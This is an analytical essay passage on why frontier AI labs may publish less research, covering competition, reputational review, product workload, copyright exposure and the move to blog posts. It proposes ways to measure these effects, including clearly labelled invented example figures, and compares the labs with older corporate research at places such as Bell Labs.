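| | Attackers could use it | Attackers have little use for it |
|---|---|---|
| **Rivals could use it** | A way to train models to find software flaws | A cheaper way to train any model |
| **Rivals have little use for it** | A trick that defeats a retired model's safeguards | A comparison in which Gemini does badly |

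A lab worried only about helping competitors would withhold a cheaper training method but publish a trick for misusing models, while a lab worried only about misuse would do the reverse. Neither would have a reason to withhold a comparison that made Gemini look bad, but DeepMind reportedly blocked papers of that kind, presumably to protect its reputation. Outsiders can't infer a lab's motives from what it withholds, because they see only what it publishes. They would need a record of the papers that the lab's internal reviewers delayed or refused, with the subject and reason for each.

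The safety share also doesn't separate the safety explanation from the competitive one. OpenAI predicted in its Charter that concern about safety would raise the share, and Anthropic's policy of withholding only capabilities research would raise it for competitive reasons. Strauss and colleagues found a higher safety share at companies than at universities, which fits both explanations. Companies could also have reached a higher share simply by hiring more safety researchers.

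Some of the companies' recent worries are plainly commercial. Reuters reported that when Anthropic and OpenAI negotiated with outside evaluators in 2026, they discussed having employees watch the evaluators work and barring the evaluators from working at another lab at the same time. Such a ban would do little to prevent misuse by criminals. But the talks concerned access to the companies' offices and unpublished work, so they are only indirect evidence about their papers.

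### Product work or stricter review?

Google DeepMind appears to have published fewer papers in 2024 than in 2023, but it is difficult to tell whether restrictions on publishing or a lack of time explains the fall. After its 2023 merger, the lab changed its publication policy and put more of its resources into Gemini, and either change could have contributed. ITdaily reports that teams working on Gemini products got more resources than research teams. One engineer told Nolan they had worked 60-hour weeks for a long time. People with that schedule may write fewer papers even if they are allowed to publish.

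Gemini 2.5 Pro's late safety report is more consistent with pressure to ship products than with secrecy. A rival would learn little from a table of safety test results, and preparing one takes time. But lack of time can't explain a six-month embargo on a finished paper.

Annual counts after 2024 should help distinguish an embargo from a lasting reduction. An embargo lowers the annual count only once, but the count will stay low if DeepMind keeps refusing to publish papers or its researchers still have no time to write them. A recovery in 2025 would suggest that delay caused much of the fall.

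A better test would follow individual people. Google's technical reports on Gemini name their contributors, so researchers could compare the later papers of people on those lists with the papers of colleagues who never worked on Gemini. In an invented example, 300 Gemini contributors wrote 150 papers a year before the merger, and so did 300 of their colleagues:

| Invented result | Gemini contributors | Colleagues | Likely cause |
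|---|---|---|---|
| Before the merger | 150 | 150 | |
| After, version A | 30 | 140 | Product work |
| After, version B | 85 | 85 | Stricter review for everyone |

The total afterwards is 170 papers in both versions, so a count for the whole lab could not distinguish them. The individual figures would still need care, because Gemini contributors know more that Google wants to protect. A review aimed only at sensitive work would therefore also reduce their output most and produce something like version A. Comparing their papers on unrelated subjects, such as robotics or biology, would help, because a shortage of time should reduce those papers too, while a review aimed at Gemini secrets should not.

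References could provide a rough measure of delay. Authors usually cite recent work, so if a lab starts to hold finished papers for six months, the newest reference in each paper should be about six months older on the day of posting. If the typical age of the newest reference grew from one month to seven at DeepMind but stayed at one month at Stanford, that would be good evidence of an embargo, though authors can hide the delay by adding newer references before they post.

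OpenAI's pause in August 2026 may offer a similar test. Its staff should publish more capabilities research over the following year if training large models had left them too little time to write papers, but not if they had held back because of competition. The test is imperfect because OpenAI moved resources to safety at the same time, which would raise the number of safety papers and could lower the number of capabilities papers under either explanation. Researchers would also have to separate the October preprints from work that the pause made possible.

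### Legal exposure

Even the labs that disclosed nearly everything else about their models were vague about training data. Competition can explain some of this, since a good dataset is valuable. But a company that publishes its model's size, settings and weights while hiding its data sources is probably also worried about something else, most obviously copyright. In 2025, Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion to settle a lawsuit by authors whose books it had downloaded from pirate libraries.

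Fear of copyright claims doesn't explain why OpenAI withheld GPT-4's parameter count, because disclosing it wouldn't give an author grounds to sue. Researchers could separate this motive from others by looking at companies that own or license all their training data. If those companies describe their data fully but withhold their training methods, legal exposure is probably why other companies don't describe theirs.

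Google's review of sensitive topics would be expected to have a different effect, reducing the number of papers on subjects such as bias. Strauss and colleagues did find declining interest in ethics and bias at the companies they studied. Changing research fashions could have caused this as easily as legal review, so researchers would need to check whether Google's papers on the listed subjects fell after 2020 relative to Microsoft's and those of universities. Even a steady count could conceal the effect, because it would include papers that reviewers had softened. Dean said in 2020 that Google's researchers had published more than 200 papers on responsible AI in a year, but that figure doesn't show whether any had been softened.

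### Posts instead of papers

The move to blogs is easy to see at OpenAI. The "Publication" page of OpenAI's *Research* showed six items dated between 26 October and 6 November 2026, all posts on the company's own website. At that rate, OpenAI would publish about 180 items a year, compared with roughly a dozen papers a year in Strauss and colleagues' data. Two weeks is too short for a reliable rate, and the items vary. They include a benchmark for laboratory work, an account of how OpenAI detects misbehaving models, and an article about engineers who use ChatGPT and Codex, which is closer to marketing than research.

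Researchers now announce some results without even a blog post. In July 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced on social media that he had used Claude Fable 5 to find a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture, a long-standing problem in algebra. His posts linked to calculations that anyone could check, and other mathematicians soon confirmed the result (Hammersley, 2026, *Frontier models, transparency and trust*). Alpöge shared the essential result immediately, but a count of papers or preprints would not have included it that day.

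A shift to blogs could explain the low paper counts at OpenAI and Anthropic without any increase in secrecy, but it can't explain the missing details, since a blog post can include a parameter count as easily as a paper can. Researchers could tell whether a lab had moved its research or stopped sharing it by counting posts and papers from every lab under the same rules and scoring both for detail. They would need to set a minimum standard of substance for posts, or an article about engineers would count as much as a benchmark.

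### Earlier corporate research

Companies outside AI were publishing a shrinking share of the world's scientific papers long before ChatGPT. Vincent Larivière, Cassidy Sugimoto and colleagues found that industry's share halved between 1980 and 2014, to about 3%, while universities' share rose by about ten percentage points to nearly 80%. Times Higher Education's *Tech giants lagging on publishing record* (2018) reports their comparison of modern technology companies with Bell Labs, the research division of the telephone company AT&T. Bell Labs published thousands of papers a year in the 1980s. Google published a couple of hundred a year at most and Apple fewer than ten, though by 2014 both were filing more than 2,000 patents a year.

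A falling share does not necessarily mean fewer papers, here or at the AI conferences. The researchers suggested possible causes, including fear of losing trade secrets, the outsourcing of basic research to universities, and a publishing system that academics dominate. Their list resembles the one for AI labs, and their counts could not distinguish between the causes either.

The economists Ashish Arora, Sharon Belenzon and Andrea Patacconi studied large companies between 1980 and 2006 and found that company scientists published less in a range of industries. The value companies gained from scientific research also fell, while the value of their patents held steady. They linked the change to globalisation and to companies concentrating on fewer lines of business. They did not think companies were simply publishing less of what they discovered.

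The older companies withdrew from science and increasingly got their ideas from universities, whereas AI companies hired professors and built computing systems that universities can't afford. AI companies also published more papers over most of the period. A drop in papers at a chemical company in 1995 probably meant it was doing less research, but a drop at an AI lab in 2024 could mean the lab was doing more research and keeping the results private.

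The comparison with Bell Labs works better on money. AT&T had a telephone monopoly and could afford to give knowledge away. Google's search business provided similar security until late 2022, when ChatGPT appeared to threaten it and the company declared a "code red", as Nolan recounts. Google tightened its publication rules within months. The parallel is loose, however. AT&T had to spend part of its profits on research as a condition of its monopoly, according to Larivière. Google never had such an obligation.
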